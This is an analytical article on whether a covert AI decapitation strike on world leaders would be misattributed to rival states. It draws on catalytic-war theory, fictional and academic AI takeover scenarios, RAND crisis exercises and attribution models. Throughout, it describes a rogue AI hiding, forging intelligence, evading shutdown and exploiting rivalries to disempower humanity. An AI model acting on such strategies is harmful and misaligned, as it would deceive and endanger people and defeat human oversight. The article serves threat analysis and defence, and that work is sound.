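# Misattribution of a covert global decapitation strike to rival states

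## The scenario and the argument built on it

A decapitation strike is an attack that aims to disable a state or organisation by killing or removing its leaders. In the usual military case, one state attacks another and the victim has little doubt who did it. In a hypothetical case from the study of AI risk, presidents, prime ministers and senior commanders die in many capitals within a few hours, and no government, army or terrorist group claims responsibility. The attacker is a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts under no human's orders and against the intentions of its developers and of the person, company or state running it. It makes no demands and gives no sign that it exists.

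The deputies and generals who take over must then decide who killed their predecessors. Attribution is the name for that process and for the judgment at the end of it; misattribution is blaming an attack on a party that did not carry it out. The argument built on the scenario is that misattribution would do much of the attacker's work. Governments that might have joined forces against an AI would turn on each other, and the AI would need only to keep quiet. Its steps are these:

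1. The strike succeeds. Enough leaders in enough states die or lose the capacity to govern.
2. Nobody claims it, and nothing points plainly to an AI.
3. The survivors suspect the rivals they already had.
4. Suspicion leads them to mobilise or to retaliate.
5. States at war with one another cannot cooperate against the AI.

Each step presupposes the earlier ones, so the whole argument can be no more probable than its least likely step and is probably much less probable. For illustration, if each of the five steps had an 80% chance of holding, given those before it, the whole argument would have about a 33% chance of holding (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). It is therefore not enough for each step to sound likely on its own.

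The argument also has a shorter form that doesn't require a war. Suspicion alone might keep governments from sharing autopsy results, network records and intelligence, and without sharing them they might never find the culprit. A critic who shows that step 4 is unlikely therefore still has to show that frightened, distrustful governments would work together in peacetime.

The argument assumes that the strike succeeds, because it concerns what happens afterwards. A partial failure would leave some leaders alive and perhaps some equipment captured, which would weaken every later step. The remaining steps can be tested against evidence, though of very different kinds. Evidence on how often attackers stay silent, and how governments assign blame when they do, bears on step 2. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) considers a future in which confident attribution becomes impossible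 because AI is used to produce disinformation that hides the perpetrator. That would help the attacker at step 2, but it would also work against the attacker, because a government that knows it cannot trust its own attribution has less reason to act on it.

Step 3 can be tested against past cases in which people blamed the wrong party for a leader's death, or someone disguised an attack as the work of another state. History is less help with the scenario's most striking feature, the deaths of leaders in many rival capitals at once. Judging what investigators would infer from that pattern requires reasoning about probabilities more than precedent. Whether they could recognise an AI as the attacker is a technical question, and the AI intrusions of 2026 provide some early evidence on it. Step 4 depends on who may order retaliation once the leaders are dead, and on whether states go to war over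 blame they cannot prove. Step 5 depends on how governments behave in a crisis over AI, which RAND studies through exercises that simulate a meeting of the US National Security Council's Principals Committee.

### Catalytic war

The argument applies an idea about seventy years old to a new kind of attacker. Strategists call a war between two states catalytic when a third party deliberately causes it. Hayes (2018) recounts in *Non-State Terrorism and Inadvertent Nuclear War* that American strategists of the 1950s feared that a small nuclear power, by which they meant China, might start a nuclear war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist who founded the Hudson Institute, explained that the small state's motive would be to gain relative power, since it would come out of such a war as the least damaged of the three.

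Kahn (1962) also saw how an attacker could hide. In *Some Problems in the Near Future*, he asked how a nation should react if missiles from Polaris-type submarines, then the American model, destroyed two of its cities and it could not tell which of several countries with such submarines had fired. Kahn thought that an obvious suspect could increase the danger, because a third power that attacks under cover of that suspect runs less risk. This is the original form of step 3. By this reasoning, a bitter rivalry between two great powers helps anyone else who wishes to attack either of them. But Kahn's example has a single victim, and it is much less clear that the reasoning holds when the obvious suspect has lost its own leaders on the same day.

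Kobe formalized the idea the same year in *A theory of catalytic war* (1962), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. According to Hayes, Kobe derived a set of matrices for each country, covering suspicion, retaliation, destruction, casualties and the utility of a catalytic war. Separating suspicion from retaliation is useful because a state can strongly suspect a rival and do nothing about it. Steps 3 and 4 therefore need separate evidence.

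Hayes reports that the fear soon faded in the 1960s, because either superpower could retaliate overwhelmingly against a small state that tried to start a catalytic war. It returned at the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet collapse left several new states with nuclear weapons on their soil, India and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons, and terrorist groups began to seek them. No catalytic nuclear war has occurred, and many strategists have thought the idea unworkable.

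The superpowers' reassurance came from deterrence, which works on a third party only if the victims can identify it and destroy something it values. China had cities they could destroy, but a rogue AI has no territory or population, and the scenario assumes that nobody knows it is there. It could still be attacked through the computers it runs on, which have owners and locations, but only people who already knew they were dealing with an AI could make that threat.

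Johnson (2021) updated the concept in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. A shorter version, the Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, describes what Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack", in which a third party attacks two states and convinces each that the other is responsible. In the example, a non-state group runs a deceptive cyber operation against two nuclear-armed rivals, and each blames the other. One concludes that a larger attack is coming and strikes first, which the other sees as unprovoked aggression.

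This is the closest published scenario to the decapitation strike, because both sides are victims and both are wrong. Johnson argues that leaders in a crisis tend to assume the worst of each other and are less likely to insist on careful attribution before they act, which makes the error more likely. If so, a strike in a quiet year would be less likely to start a war than one during a crisis. For a related scenario built on false reports of missile movements, Johnson allows that private diplomacy or technical detection might expose the deception in time. In all these examples, however, the third party is human and uses AI as a tool.

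### An AI as the third party

In *How AI Takeover Might Happen in Two Years* (2025), the AI safety researcher Josh Clymer tells a story in which the third party is the AI itself. Clymer calls the story a nightmare and says it is not a prediction. An AI named U3, built by a fictional American company, has secretly prepared a weapon that could kill most of humanity. The surviving armed forces would fight back, so U3 first arranges for the strongest of them to fight each other. It uses forged intelligence to persuade the American government that China is about to invade Taiwan, and the Chinese government that the United States is plotting a preemptive strike on China's AI supply chains. A counterfeit order then leads an American warship to fire. In two weeks of war, both sides use up most of their conventional long-range missiles. The war does not lead to the nuclear exchange U3 wanted, partly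 because national security officials have grown suspicious of how it began, but U3 releases its weapon anyway.

At that point the United States and China, which have been at war for a few weeks, arrange an emergency treaty without knowing that an AI is behind the epidemic. Fiction is poor evidence of what states would do, but this is a detailed attempt to imagine an AI winning, and in it step 4 goes only half as far as the AI intended and step 5 fails, though too late to save most people. Some months later only 3% of humanity is alive. The two governments cooperate because the epidemic keeps killing people in both countries, whoever caused it. A decapitation strike might not create a shared emergency like this, because the killing ends once the leaders are dead, leaving the question of guilt, which tends to divide governments.

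Panda (2026), a nuclear policy fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, approaches the subject from nuclear strategy in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*. The paper starts from the usual definition of catalytic nuclear war, in which a party C stands to gain from a war or crisis between two nuclear-armed adversaries, A and B. Earlier writers nearly always cast a smaller nuclear state, an ally or a terrorist group as C. Panda argues that C can now be a "self-sovereign" AI agent, or a group of them. Such an agent earns the money to pay for its own computing and so does not depend on one laboratory's machines, which makes it hard to shut down.

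Such an agent need not interact with nuclear weapons or want a war. Panda thinks that reasonably well-aligned agents should not set out to cause one, and worries more that they might pursue ordinary aims, such as getting more computing power, in ways that inflame a crisis. In the case closest to the decapitation argument, A and B are competing to regulate advanced AI, and their rules begin to threaten the infrastructure C runs on. C then has a motive to manufacture a crisis between them, and might do so with a false flag, an attack made to look like someone else's work.

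In another of Panda's cases, A detects the AI deep in a crisis but cannot firmly establish who runs it, and under pressure and fear comes to believe that B does. Similarly, investigators of the leaders' deaths could correctly conclude that an AI had killed them but blame a rival state for operating it, in which case Step 3 would still hold.

Panda presents all this as a possibility that deserves theoretical attention, and grants that its plausibility depends on assumptions about alignment and infrastructure. The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of 2026 did not meet the central premise. The agents were rogue, but Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose* points out that they ran on OpenAI's own hardware and did not copy themselves or try to obtain other computers, so someone could have shut them down.

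Neither Clymer nor Panda discusses mass assassination. Clymer's AI deceives leaders and needs them alive, because the president takes the war to Congress and gets the votes. Panda writes about crises between states with working governments. A decapitation strike would kill the people who are misled in these accounts, and it is far from obvious that their successors would be easier to mislead or quicker to fight.

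Broader surveys do not fill the gap. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts the ways AI could lead to human extinction by who, if anyone, intends the killing: nobody, states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. In its story of intentional killing by AI, the systems announce that they have taken over the internet and many robots, and humanity splits over whether to accept them. In another story, a robotics company covertly attacks its own government, partly to make that government more willing to attack a foreign adversary, but the government traces the attack to the company.

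Searches found no published work that sets out this exact scenario, in which an AI kills leaders in many countries, no one claims responsibility, and rival states blame each other. The five steps are therefore a reconstruction. Parts of it draw on well-regarded work, but no author has yet had to defend the way those parts fit together.

### Three kinds of wrong blame

People can blame the wrong state for quite different reasons, and examples of one are easily taken as evidence for another.

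The simplest way for the victims to blame a rival state is an honest mistake, in which nobody deceives them but they reason badly or from poor information. *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* (Biddle, 2026) retells CNN reporting on a near miss in the spring of 2026. An analyst at US Special Operations Command used a language model to write an intelligence report, which indicated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was false, and American forces had already prepared to intercept the ship. A false belief about a rival, held in good faith, was enough to set armed forces in motion, even with no attack and no deceiver. The plain scenario relies on mistakes of this sort, because the AI does nothing after the strike except stay silent.

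An attacker may also plant evidence, as Clymer's AI does with its forged intelligence. This gives the victims a particular culprit and leaves less to chance than staying silent. But it is also riskier, because each forgery could help identify the forger, and investigators who detect one learn that somebody wanted them to blame that state. An AI that planted evidence in a dozen capitals would have to keep a dozen false stories consistent, at least if the investigators shared their findings.

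Finally, a government may blame a rival because doing so is convenient. The incident is then a pretext, something real or staged that the government uses to justify an action it has already decided on. Kahn described a staged pretext in which a large power could counterfeit a missile launch by a small one, disarm the small power by force, and count on applause for punishing such dangerous irresponsibility. Clymer's president fits this pattern less neatly, because the first shot surprises him and he is not sure whether it is a disaster or a stroke of luck. Planted evidence starts the war, but he keeps it going because it suits him. He will not admit an error to the voters, and he privately urges Congress to treat the affair as an opportunity to set China back.

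Better forensic work can correct an honest mistake and may expose a forgery. It can do little against a government that already wanted the war, except drive away some of its allies. Historical cases in which a state used a killing as an excuse to attack an enemy it had already chosen give some support to step 4, because they show that unclaimed deaths are useful to such governments. They show very little about how investigators go wrong when they are trying to get the answer right, so counting them as mistakes would make step 3 look better supported than it is.

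## Why a joint response depends on recognising the AI

Misattribution helps a rogue AI only if governments that knew the truth would respond in a way more dangerous to it. Hiding gains the AI very little if those governments would fail to cooperate anyway. Blaming the wrong party also does the survivors little harm if the defences that matter are ones any frightened government would put up, whoever it blamed. The most direct evidence comes from exercises in which American officials and analysts had to respond to a rogue AI's attack before they knew an AI was behind it.

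### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published in October 2025 by RAND, an American policy research organisation, describes four runs of a scenario named Robot Insurgency. RAND held the runs over two months starting in spring 2025. Each lasted two hours and had a different group of players. They played the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. The players had to work out what the crisis meant for the United States, discuss the options and recommend a course to the president.

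In the first turn, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on computer-controlled machines, including self-driving cars, drones, robots and the equipment that runs water and power supplies. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and a fictional intelligence assessment reported similar attacks around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second turn, set a week later, they received confirmation that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through computer systems worldwide and were taking control of factories. The agents had no known motive and did not communicate.

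Every group spent part of the first turn debating who was responsible, because their preferred response depended on the answer. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted an assertive response that would prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If it was terrorists, they might want a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they would need China's help quickly to lock down networks before the agents spread. The players considered these responses mutually exclusive, since the United States could hardly rush forces toward the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close collaboration.

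The sharpest conflict is between the first response and the other two. A government that wrongly blamed terrorists for an AI's attack could still talk to Beijing, and could change course fairly easily once it learned the truth. Wrongly blaming China would do more than any other mistake to make a joint response difficult. The decapitation argument therefore requires the survivors to blame a rival state, not just fail to suspect an AI.

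Fear of a second attack would make it harder to wait until it was clear who was responsible for the first. Players in all four runs worried about what might come next, and said this uncertainty would push them toward more aggressive and preventive measures. The successors of murdered leaders would also worry about being killed themselves.

Players did find what they called "no-regret options", measures worth taking whoever was behind the attack. They would strengthen the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and of military assets such as command and communications systems, isolate data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and plan how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

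Once they knew about the AI, all four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. They wanted a back channel to Beijing on rogue AI opened before any crisis, so that both sides would already be familiar with the threat. They also asked for ways to deter China and other states from exploiting the emergency. Each request is sensible by itself, but Beijing would receive the appeal for help and the show of force at about the same time. The two governments have since agreed to create a channel for AI incidents. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, describes it as having no enforcement or verification.

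This evidence is thin. The four groups had 50 players in total, 17 of them current or former government officials, and nine of the twelve players in the third run were junior analysts. RAND also made small changes to the scenario between runs. By comparison, *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a later report from the same series, drew on ten runs and 119 participants for a scenario about an AI-designed virus. Everyone in the Robot Insurgency runs played an American official, so the results don't show how Beijing would have answered the call.

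The exercise also involved a different kind of attack. Unlike a decapitation strike, a cyberattack that is still spreading keeps giving analysts evidence to examine and governments a common emergency. The committee in the exercise had all its members alive, and they went from not knowing the culprit to being certain of it in a single briefing. Real investigators would more likely reach a stage at which they thought an AI was the probable culprit and China a possible one, and the exercise did not test what a government does then. Smith and colleagues have suggested new runs in which players can analyse and attribute the attack quickly, which would come closer to testing whether better attribution changes the outcome.

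### A model of unity against a common threat

The players assumed that working with China would improve their chances against the AI. How much it would help, if at all, depends on how strong the AI is. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) offers a simple model of this. Park and Tegmark built it to explain why artists, actors and writers whose work AI was taking over got so little help from people whose jobs might go next. In the model, a movement to stop AI from replacing human workers competes with a movement to let it happen. But the mathematics describes any contest between two sides that may each be divided, and Park and Tegmark also apply it to Napoleon's wars.

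Suppose the human side has a total strength F and is split into m equal parts. The opponent has a strength of sF, so that s measures how much stronger it is, and is split into n parts. They fight one battle at a time, part against part, and the chance of winning a battle is proportional to the strength of the part that fights it. Writing x for sm/n, the human side wins each battle with probability

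p = 1 / (1 + x)

After every battle the front moves one place into the loser's territory. The human side wins the whole contest when the front has passed all n of the opponent's parts, and loses when it has passed all m of its own. This is a version of the gambler's ruin, a standard problem in probability theory, and its solution gives the human side's overall chance of winning as

q = (1 − x^m) / (1 − x^(m+n))

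except when x = 1, where q = m/(m+n).

Splitting up makes each part weaker, and so each battle harder to win, but it also forces the opponent to push the front further before it has won everything. Park and Tegmark prove that against a sufficiently strong opponent the first effect outweighs the second. For all large enough values of s, the human side does best when it is completely united (m = 1), and its chances fall toward zero as the number of parts grows.

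For example, suppose there is one AI (n = 1), twice as strong as all the states put together (s = 2). If the states are united, they fight a single battle and win it with probability 1/3. If they are split into two equal blocs, each bloc faces an opponent four times its own strength and wins a battle with probability 1/5. The divided states win the contest if they win the first battle. If they lose it, they have a 1/5 chance of fighting back to the starting point and a 4/5 chance of losing everything. Their probability of winning the contest is therefore q = 1/5 + (4/5)(1/5)q, which gives q = 5/21, or about 0.24. The formula gives the same number, and the table lists results for some other cases.

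| Strength of the AI (s) | United | Two parts | Three parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

Against a single opponent, the states do better united than split into two blocs whenever the AI has more than half their combined strength. Below that threshold, they do slightly better as two blocs.

This is a problem for the decapitation argument. An AI that relies on its victims to fight one another presumably cannot beat them in the open, so s may well be small, and when s is small the model gives little reason to think unity is decisive. Two blocs that each knew about the AI and fought it separately might do perfectly well. However, every part in the model always fights the opponent, whereas a bloc that does not know about the AI does not fight it. The survivors may most need each bloc to recognise the AI, whether or not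 the blocs form an alliance.

The model also leaves out the worst consequence of wrong blame, which is that the divided parts attack each other rather than just failing to combine. As a rough estimate, if the two blocs in the example went to war and destroyed half of their combined strength, s would rise from 2 to 4 and their chance of beating the AI would drop from 0.24 to 0.12. That drop is larger than the one caused by disunity alone.

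Park and Tegmark also model when the members of a divided side would agree to unite. Uniting requires an immediate sacrifice from each member, and any member can veto it. A member agrees only if the improvement in the chance of winning, multiplied by what victory is worth to it over time, exceeds its sacrifice. In the example, going from two blocs to one improves the chance by 2/21, so each bloc would have to value victory at more than 10.5 times its sacrifice. Park and Tegmark list five kinds of member that tend to hold back: the myopic, who care little about the future; the naive, who underrate the harm defeat would do them; collaborationists, who expect to gain from the opponent's victory; defeatists, who think the struggle is lost; and the complacent, who think it is practically won.

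The list does not include misattribution, because every member in the model knows who the opponent is. The closest item on it is complacency, which Park and Tegmark represent as a mistaken belief that s is close to zero. A government that does not know the AI exists is in effect complacent, and sees no benefit in uniting against it. Discovering the AI would solve only that problem, and might not solve even that, because a government may know of an AI and still underestimate it.

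### Evidence on common enemies

Research supports the idea that rivals unite against a common enemy. According to the Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP), many studies since the 1950s have found that even hostile groups begin to like each other when they face the same enemy. SPSP gives the example of a walk at the 1985 Geneva summit, when Ronald Reagan asked Mikhail Gorbachev whether the Soviet Union would help if aliens attacked the United States, and Gorbachev said it would. Reagan was assuming that both men would know the attackers were aliens.

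The classic experiment on reconciling rival groups is less direct evidence that a common enemy unites them than its reputation suggests. In 1954 the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues brought 22 boys of about eleven to a summer camp at Robbers Cave State Park in Oklahoma, in two separate groups. The groups competed for prizes and were soon raiding each other's cabins. Shared meals and films did not help. Hostility fell only when the boys faced problems that neither group could solve alone, beginning with a failure of the camp's water supply, which the staff had secretly caused and blamed on vandals. So the boys came together mainly because they had a common task. Sherif had tried a common enemy in an earlier study, by setting boys from both groups against an outside team, and thought that this approach risked replacing a small conflict with a larger one. At Robbers Cave,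 the boys needed to know that the water was off, but they could look for the blockage together without knowing who had caused it.

Critics have objected that the staff steered the boys into conflict and then out of it. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist and writer Gina Perry used Sherif's archives to draw attention to a study from the previous summer, at Middle Grove in New York State, that he had abandoned. It resembles the decapitation scenario much more closely, because a hidden third party tried to start a conflict between two groups. The staff secretly damaged one group's property so that it would blame the other. When they cut down one group's flag, the boys under suspicion swore on a Bible that they had not done it, and the quarrel died down. When the staff wrecked a tent, the boys put it up again together and began to suspect the adults.

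This episode is limited evidence about states, because it involved a couple of dozen children who had made friends before the staff divided them and who could question each other face to face. Washington and Beijing have neither advantage. Still, it suggests that whether people fall for a hidden provoker depends a good deal on how much they already trusted each other and whether they can ask each other about it.

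*COMMON‐ENEMY EFFECTS* (De Jaegher, 2021) reviews economists' models of why a common enemy might increase cooperation, and counts nature as a possible enemy alongside individuals and groups. In one family of models, the threat works by making each player's contribution more critical to the result. An intelligent attacker can add a further pressure. *Collective action and the common enemy effect* (De Jaegher and Hoyer, 2016) examines the case where defenders have to set up their defences first and in plain view. An attacker that cannot commit itself to striking at random can then target anyone who has not defended, which can make a joint defence more likely under some conditions. A government that does not know that anything is choosing among targets will not feel that pressure, so a silent AI would escape one of the forces that normally push its victims together.

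COVID-19 is the largest recent test of how states respond to a shared threat. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and companies abroad began designing vaccines from it within days, without first having to settle where the virus came from. The question of origin did a great deal of damage to diplomacy. In March a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the virus to Wuhan, while President Trump was calling it the "Chinese virus". Australia called for an independent inquiry in April, and in May China put tariffs of about 80% on Australian barley, officially because of dumping. The UN Security Council took until July to back a call for ceasefires during the pandemic, largely because the United States and China disagreed over mentioning the World Health Organization (WHO). In June 2025 a WHO expert group still could not settle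 the origin, and complained that China had not provided data it had requested.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments knew what was killing people but still quarrelled over who was to blame. The dispute went no further than insults, tariffs and withheld data, and some of the most useful cooperation took place despite it. A decapitation strike would probably divide governments more deeply. Most of those who blamed China for the pandemic suspected an accident or a cover-up, but nobody could mistake the deaths of a dozen heads of government on one day for an accident.

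### Whether recognising the AI would be enough

The quarrel over COVID-19 makes Panda's worry about an AI being wrongly attributed to a rival operator look realistic. Even in a scenario with rogue agents, the RAND players asked for reliable ways to trace an agent's origin or owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, warns that an autonomous system could malfunction or exceed its instructions, and that the country it attacked might struggle to tell whether its rival had ordered the attack.

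Even if everyone agreed that the AI was nobody's agent, each government would prefer that others make the sacrifices needed to fight it, which might include shutting down data centres and AI services that their economies depend on. A state that shut down its own systems would want proof that its rivals had done the same, because any state that kept its systems running could gain an advantage. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, expects the two countries' rivalry to conflict constantly with their need to coordinate, and it advises policymakers to manage that tension because they cannot resolve it. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theoretic study of the race to build advanced AI, is more hopeful. It finds that adding accumulating risks such as misalignment to the game could create conditions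 in which rivals cooperate. Those risks can change a government's choices only if it believes in them, but the murder of a dozen leaders would be persuasive evidence once people knew that an AI was responsible.

Recognition would also free the AI to bargain. It cannot make offers while it is hiding, but once exposed it could promise one government safety or an advantage over its rivals in return for standing aside. Park and Tegmark call coalition members who accept such an offer collaborationists. Their military examples show how a known enemy can divide a coalition. In Italy in 1796, the Piedmontese and Austrians knew Napoleon was attacking them and had 52,000 men to his 38,000, but he separated them, forced Piedmont to surrender and then beat the Austrians.

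Recognition might also come too late. Many of the RAND players thought that if a rogue AI had spread as widely as the one in the scenario, an effective response might be close to impossible even with the right culprit identified.

### Whether it would be necessary

The no-regret options are the best argument that governments could respond without identifying a culprit. Isolating compromised data centres would hurt a hidden AI even if the officials who ordered it suspected Chinese hackers. In Shenk and colleagues' virus scenario, players most wanted better disease surveillance and early warning, which work the same way whoever released the virus. After a decapitation strike, governments could protect the new leaders, keep them apart and screen them for whatever had killed their predecessors. The emergency treaty in Clymer's story is a fictional example of cooperation without an identified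 culprit.

Such measures do more to protect the victims than to disarm the attacker, and blaming the wrong attacker would misdirect even these. The RAND players did not know which infrastructure was most vulnerable and wanted a list of what to unplug first. A government that suspected China would start with whatever China might have penetrated, and would have no particular reason to look at AI systems that its own companies were running. It might also come to depend more on AI systems. In every run, at least some players argued that defending against AI-enabled cyberattacks would probably require AI-enabled defences, and wanted plans for developing these quickly. That advice is reasonable if the attacker is a foreign state, but if the attacker is one of the country's own AI systems, the government could end up using that same system to guard its networks.

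## How blame is assigned when nobody claims an attack

In RAND's exercise, the players learned from a briefing that AI agents had attacked them. The successors of a murdered president would have to wait for their own investigators to reach a conclusion, and might have to decide whether to mobilise or retaliate before then.

### From the death to the accusation

Before investigators can look for an attacker, they need to know that there was an attack. A shooting is obviously an attack, but sabotage can look like an accident. For more than a year, the Stuxnet computer worm made centrifuges malfunction at Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz, and the Iranians suspected faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) recounts that European security researchers eventually found the worm.

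Once officials know that someone has killed the president, they can name suspects within hours. They ask who wanted the president dead and who could have done it, and they answer mostly from what they already know. The list of suspects is usually short (Pischedda, Cheon and Moller 2024, *Can you have it both ways?*), and one state or armed group tends to stand out.

Investigators may need weeks or years to identify an attacker from physical and digital evidence. Pathologists can examine a body in a day, but testing for an unusual poison or tracing a device's components to their supplier may take weeks. Network records may quickly show the address an intrusion came from, but the machine at that address may itself have been hacked. *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (Edwards, Furnas and colleagues, 2017) adds that people can copy, alter or delete digital records, and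 that tracing an attack to a military base doesn't show whether the government ordered it. The FBI took just under four weeks to publicly blame North Korea for the attack on Sony Pictures that came to light in November 2014, and outside experts remained sceptical until more evidence came out. After Pan Am Flight 103 exploded over Lockerbie in December 1988, investigators took about a week to confirm that a bomb had destroyed it, and prosecutors took almost three years to charge two Libyans.

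Agencies can search messages they have already intercepted for intelligence on the suspects within hours or days, but an informant or a defector may take years to appear. In the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press credit past successes to phone intercepts, computer surveillance, informants, routine police work and tips from allies, much more than to laboratory forensics.

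A government can accuse someone at any point in an investigation. American spy agencies largely agreed by late July 2016 that Russia had hacked the Democratic National Committee, but the government did not formally accuse Russia until October. The government also suspected al-Qaeda of bombing the destroyer USS Cole in 2000, but two successive presidents declined to retaliate because they could not establish responsibility with certainty. A government that wanted to act faster could accuse a rival on the first evening, based only on motive.

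The first steps in assigning blame are quick and rely on what officials already believed about their enemies, while the steps that could prove the officials wrong take weeks or months. This timing supports the argument that a covert decapitation strike could be blamed on rival states.

### What a missing claim is worth

Terrorists seldom claim responsibility for attacks, though a claim would seem to be the easiest clue to who carried them out. Abrahms and Conrad (2016), in *The Strategic Logic of Credit Claiming*, calculate that groups claimed only about one in seven terrorist attacks between 1970 and 2011. The share has fallen over time, from 61% in the 1970s to 14.5% in the late 1990s and early 2000s (American University, 2014), and to between 8% and 13% a year from 2018 to 2022 (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Groups are also less likely to claim attacks near borders, particularly attacks on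 civilians, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026).

Abrahms and Conrad attribute unclaimed attacks to a conflict of interest inside terrorist groups. Junior members often attack civilians, which tends to harden the victims' resolve and reduce support for the group, so leaders disown the attacks. They found that groups were significantly less likely to claim attacks on civilians than attacks on military targets, and that attacks on military targets also drew rival claims from several groups.

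Step 2 of the decapitation argument is that nobody claims the strike. Investigators would not find silence strange, and it would do little to make them suspect an AI. But total silence is improbable, because the killing of a dozen presidents would be the most famous attack in history, and some group that had nothing to do with it might well want the credit. *Lying About Terrorism* (Kearns, Conlon and Young, 2014) includes false claims among four kinds of lie that can serve a group's strategy, along with false flags and lies of omission, in which the group responsible says nothing. A false claim would probably help the AI at first, since investigators would have to spend time disproving it. It could also reduce the danger of war if it shifted suspicion from a rival state to a small group.

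### A calculation for one capital

Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine earlier suspicions with new evidence. Each suspect starts with a prior, the probability that it is guilty before the evidence comes in. The likelihood is the probability of seeing this evidence if that suspect is guilty. The posterior, the probability of guilt after the evidence, is

P(suspect | evidence) = P(evidence | suspect) × P(suspect) / P(evidence)

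where P(evidence) is the sum of prior times likelihood over all the suspects. Suppose that investigators in one capital know only that someone has killed the president with great skill and has not claimed it. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

| Suspect | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.300 | 0.90 |
| Other humans | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.019 | 0.06 |
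| Rogue AI | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

The products in the third column add up to 0.335, and dividing each by that total gives the posteriors, which sum to slightly more than 1 because of rounding. The evidence fits a rogue AI better than it fits anyone else, yet the investigators end up 90% sure that the rival did it. This is because the evidence mainly lowers the probability that other humans were responsible, since few of them could have managed such a killing, and most of the probability they lose goes to the rival.

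This result depends mainly on the prior. The rival starts 30 times as probable as the AI. The evidence fits the AI 1.6 times as well as it fits the rival, which leaves the rival about 19 times as probable. Even if a rogue AI were certain to kill in exactly this way, the rival would be 15 times as probable. With equal priors of one third each, the same evidence would make the AI 59% probable and the rival 37%.

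The 0.60 prior for the rival is open to question because it assumes a country in the middle of a crisis with that rival. In quieter times, a president's likeliest killers are domestic, such as lone gunmen, plotting officers or armed movements. Priors of 0.10 for the rival, 0.88 for other humans and 0.02 for the AI give posteriors of about 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and no sensible government would go to war over a 0.45 probability that the rival was responsible. The likelihoods are also open to dispute. The 0.05 for other humans has to rest on the skill of the killing, because terrorists normally don't claim attacks. If it were 0.15, the rival's posterior under the 0.60 prior would drop to 0.80.

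Investigators do worse if they leave the AI off the list entirely. A prior of zero stays at zero however well the evidence fits, because zero times any likelihood is zero. In the example, leaving out the AI would raise the rival's posterior from 0.90 to 0.94, making the investigators more confident that the rival was responsible. Statisticians advise never giving a possible event a probability of zero. They call this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland to think it possible that they might be mistaken. Investigators can follow the rule by adding an entry for "somebody we have not thought of", but they then need a likelihood for that entry, which is hard to estimate without knowing how such a culprit would probably kill a president.

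An American investigation in 1998 shows how existing suspicions can influence who is blamed. While the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq, someone broke into military computers by way of Abu Dhabi and stole data. Baliga and colleagues recount that the Defense Department first blamed Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, then traced the intrusions to three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

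All of this concerns only one capital. Deaths in other capitals on the same day are further evidence and might change the result a great deal.

### Suspects who give each other cover

The calculation treats the priors as given, but in Baliga and colleagues' model they depend on how the suspects behave, and the suspects know this. One defender faces n potential attackers. At most one of them gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees an unreliable signal of what happened, such as the location of a server or the style of a piece of code. The defender can miss a real attack, perceive an attack that did not happen, or identify the wrong attacker.

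Retaliating against attacker *i* brings the defender a benefit of yᵢ, but if *i* is innocent it also brings a cost, which the model sets at 1. Writing βᵢ for the posterior probability that *i* is guilty, the defender retaliates when

yᵢ > 1 − βᵢ

If the probability that the rival is guilty is 0.90, the government would strike back when the benefit of hitting the guilty state is more than a tenth of the harm of hitting an innocent one. The model assumes that this benefit, yᵢ, is positive. Between nuclear powers, the guilty state could destroy the retaliator, so yᵢ might well be negative, and then no degree of certainty would justify retaliation.

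The main result is that when one state becomes more aggressive, the others attack more often too. After any attack, the defender suspects the more aggressive state more and the others less, so the others face less risk of retaliation. Baliga and colleagues conclude that a defender cannot deter its enemies one at a time, and that it would be a mistake to ignore a less aggressive attacker that can hide behind a more aggressive one. This formalizes Kahn's worry about the obvious suspect.

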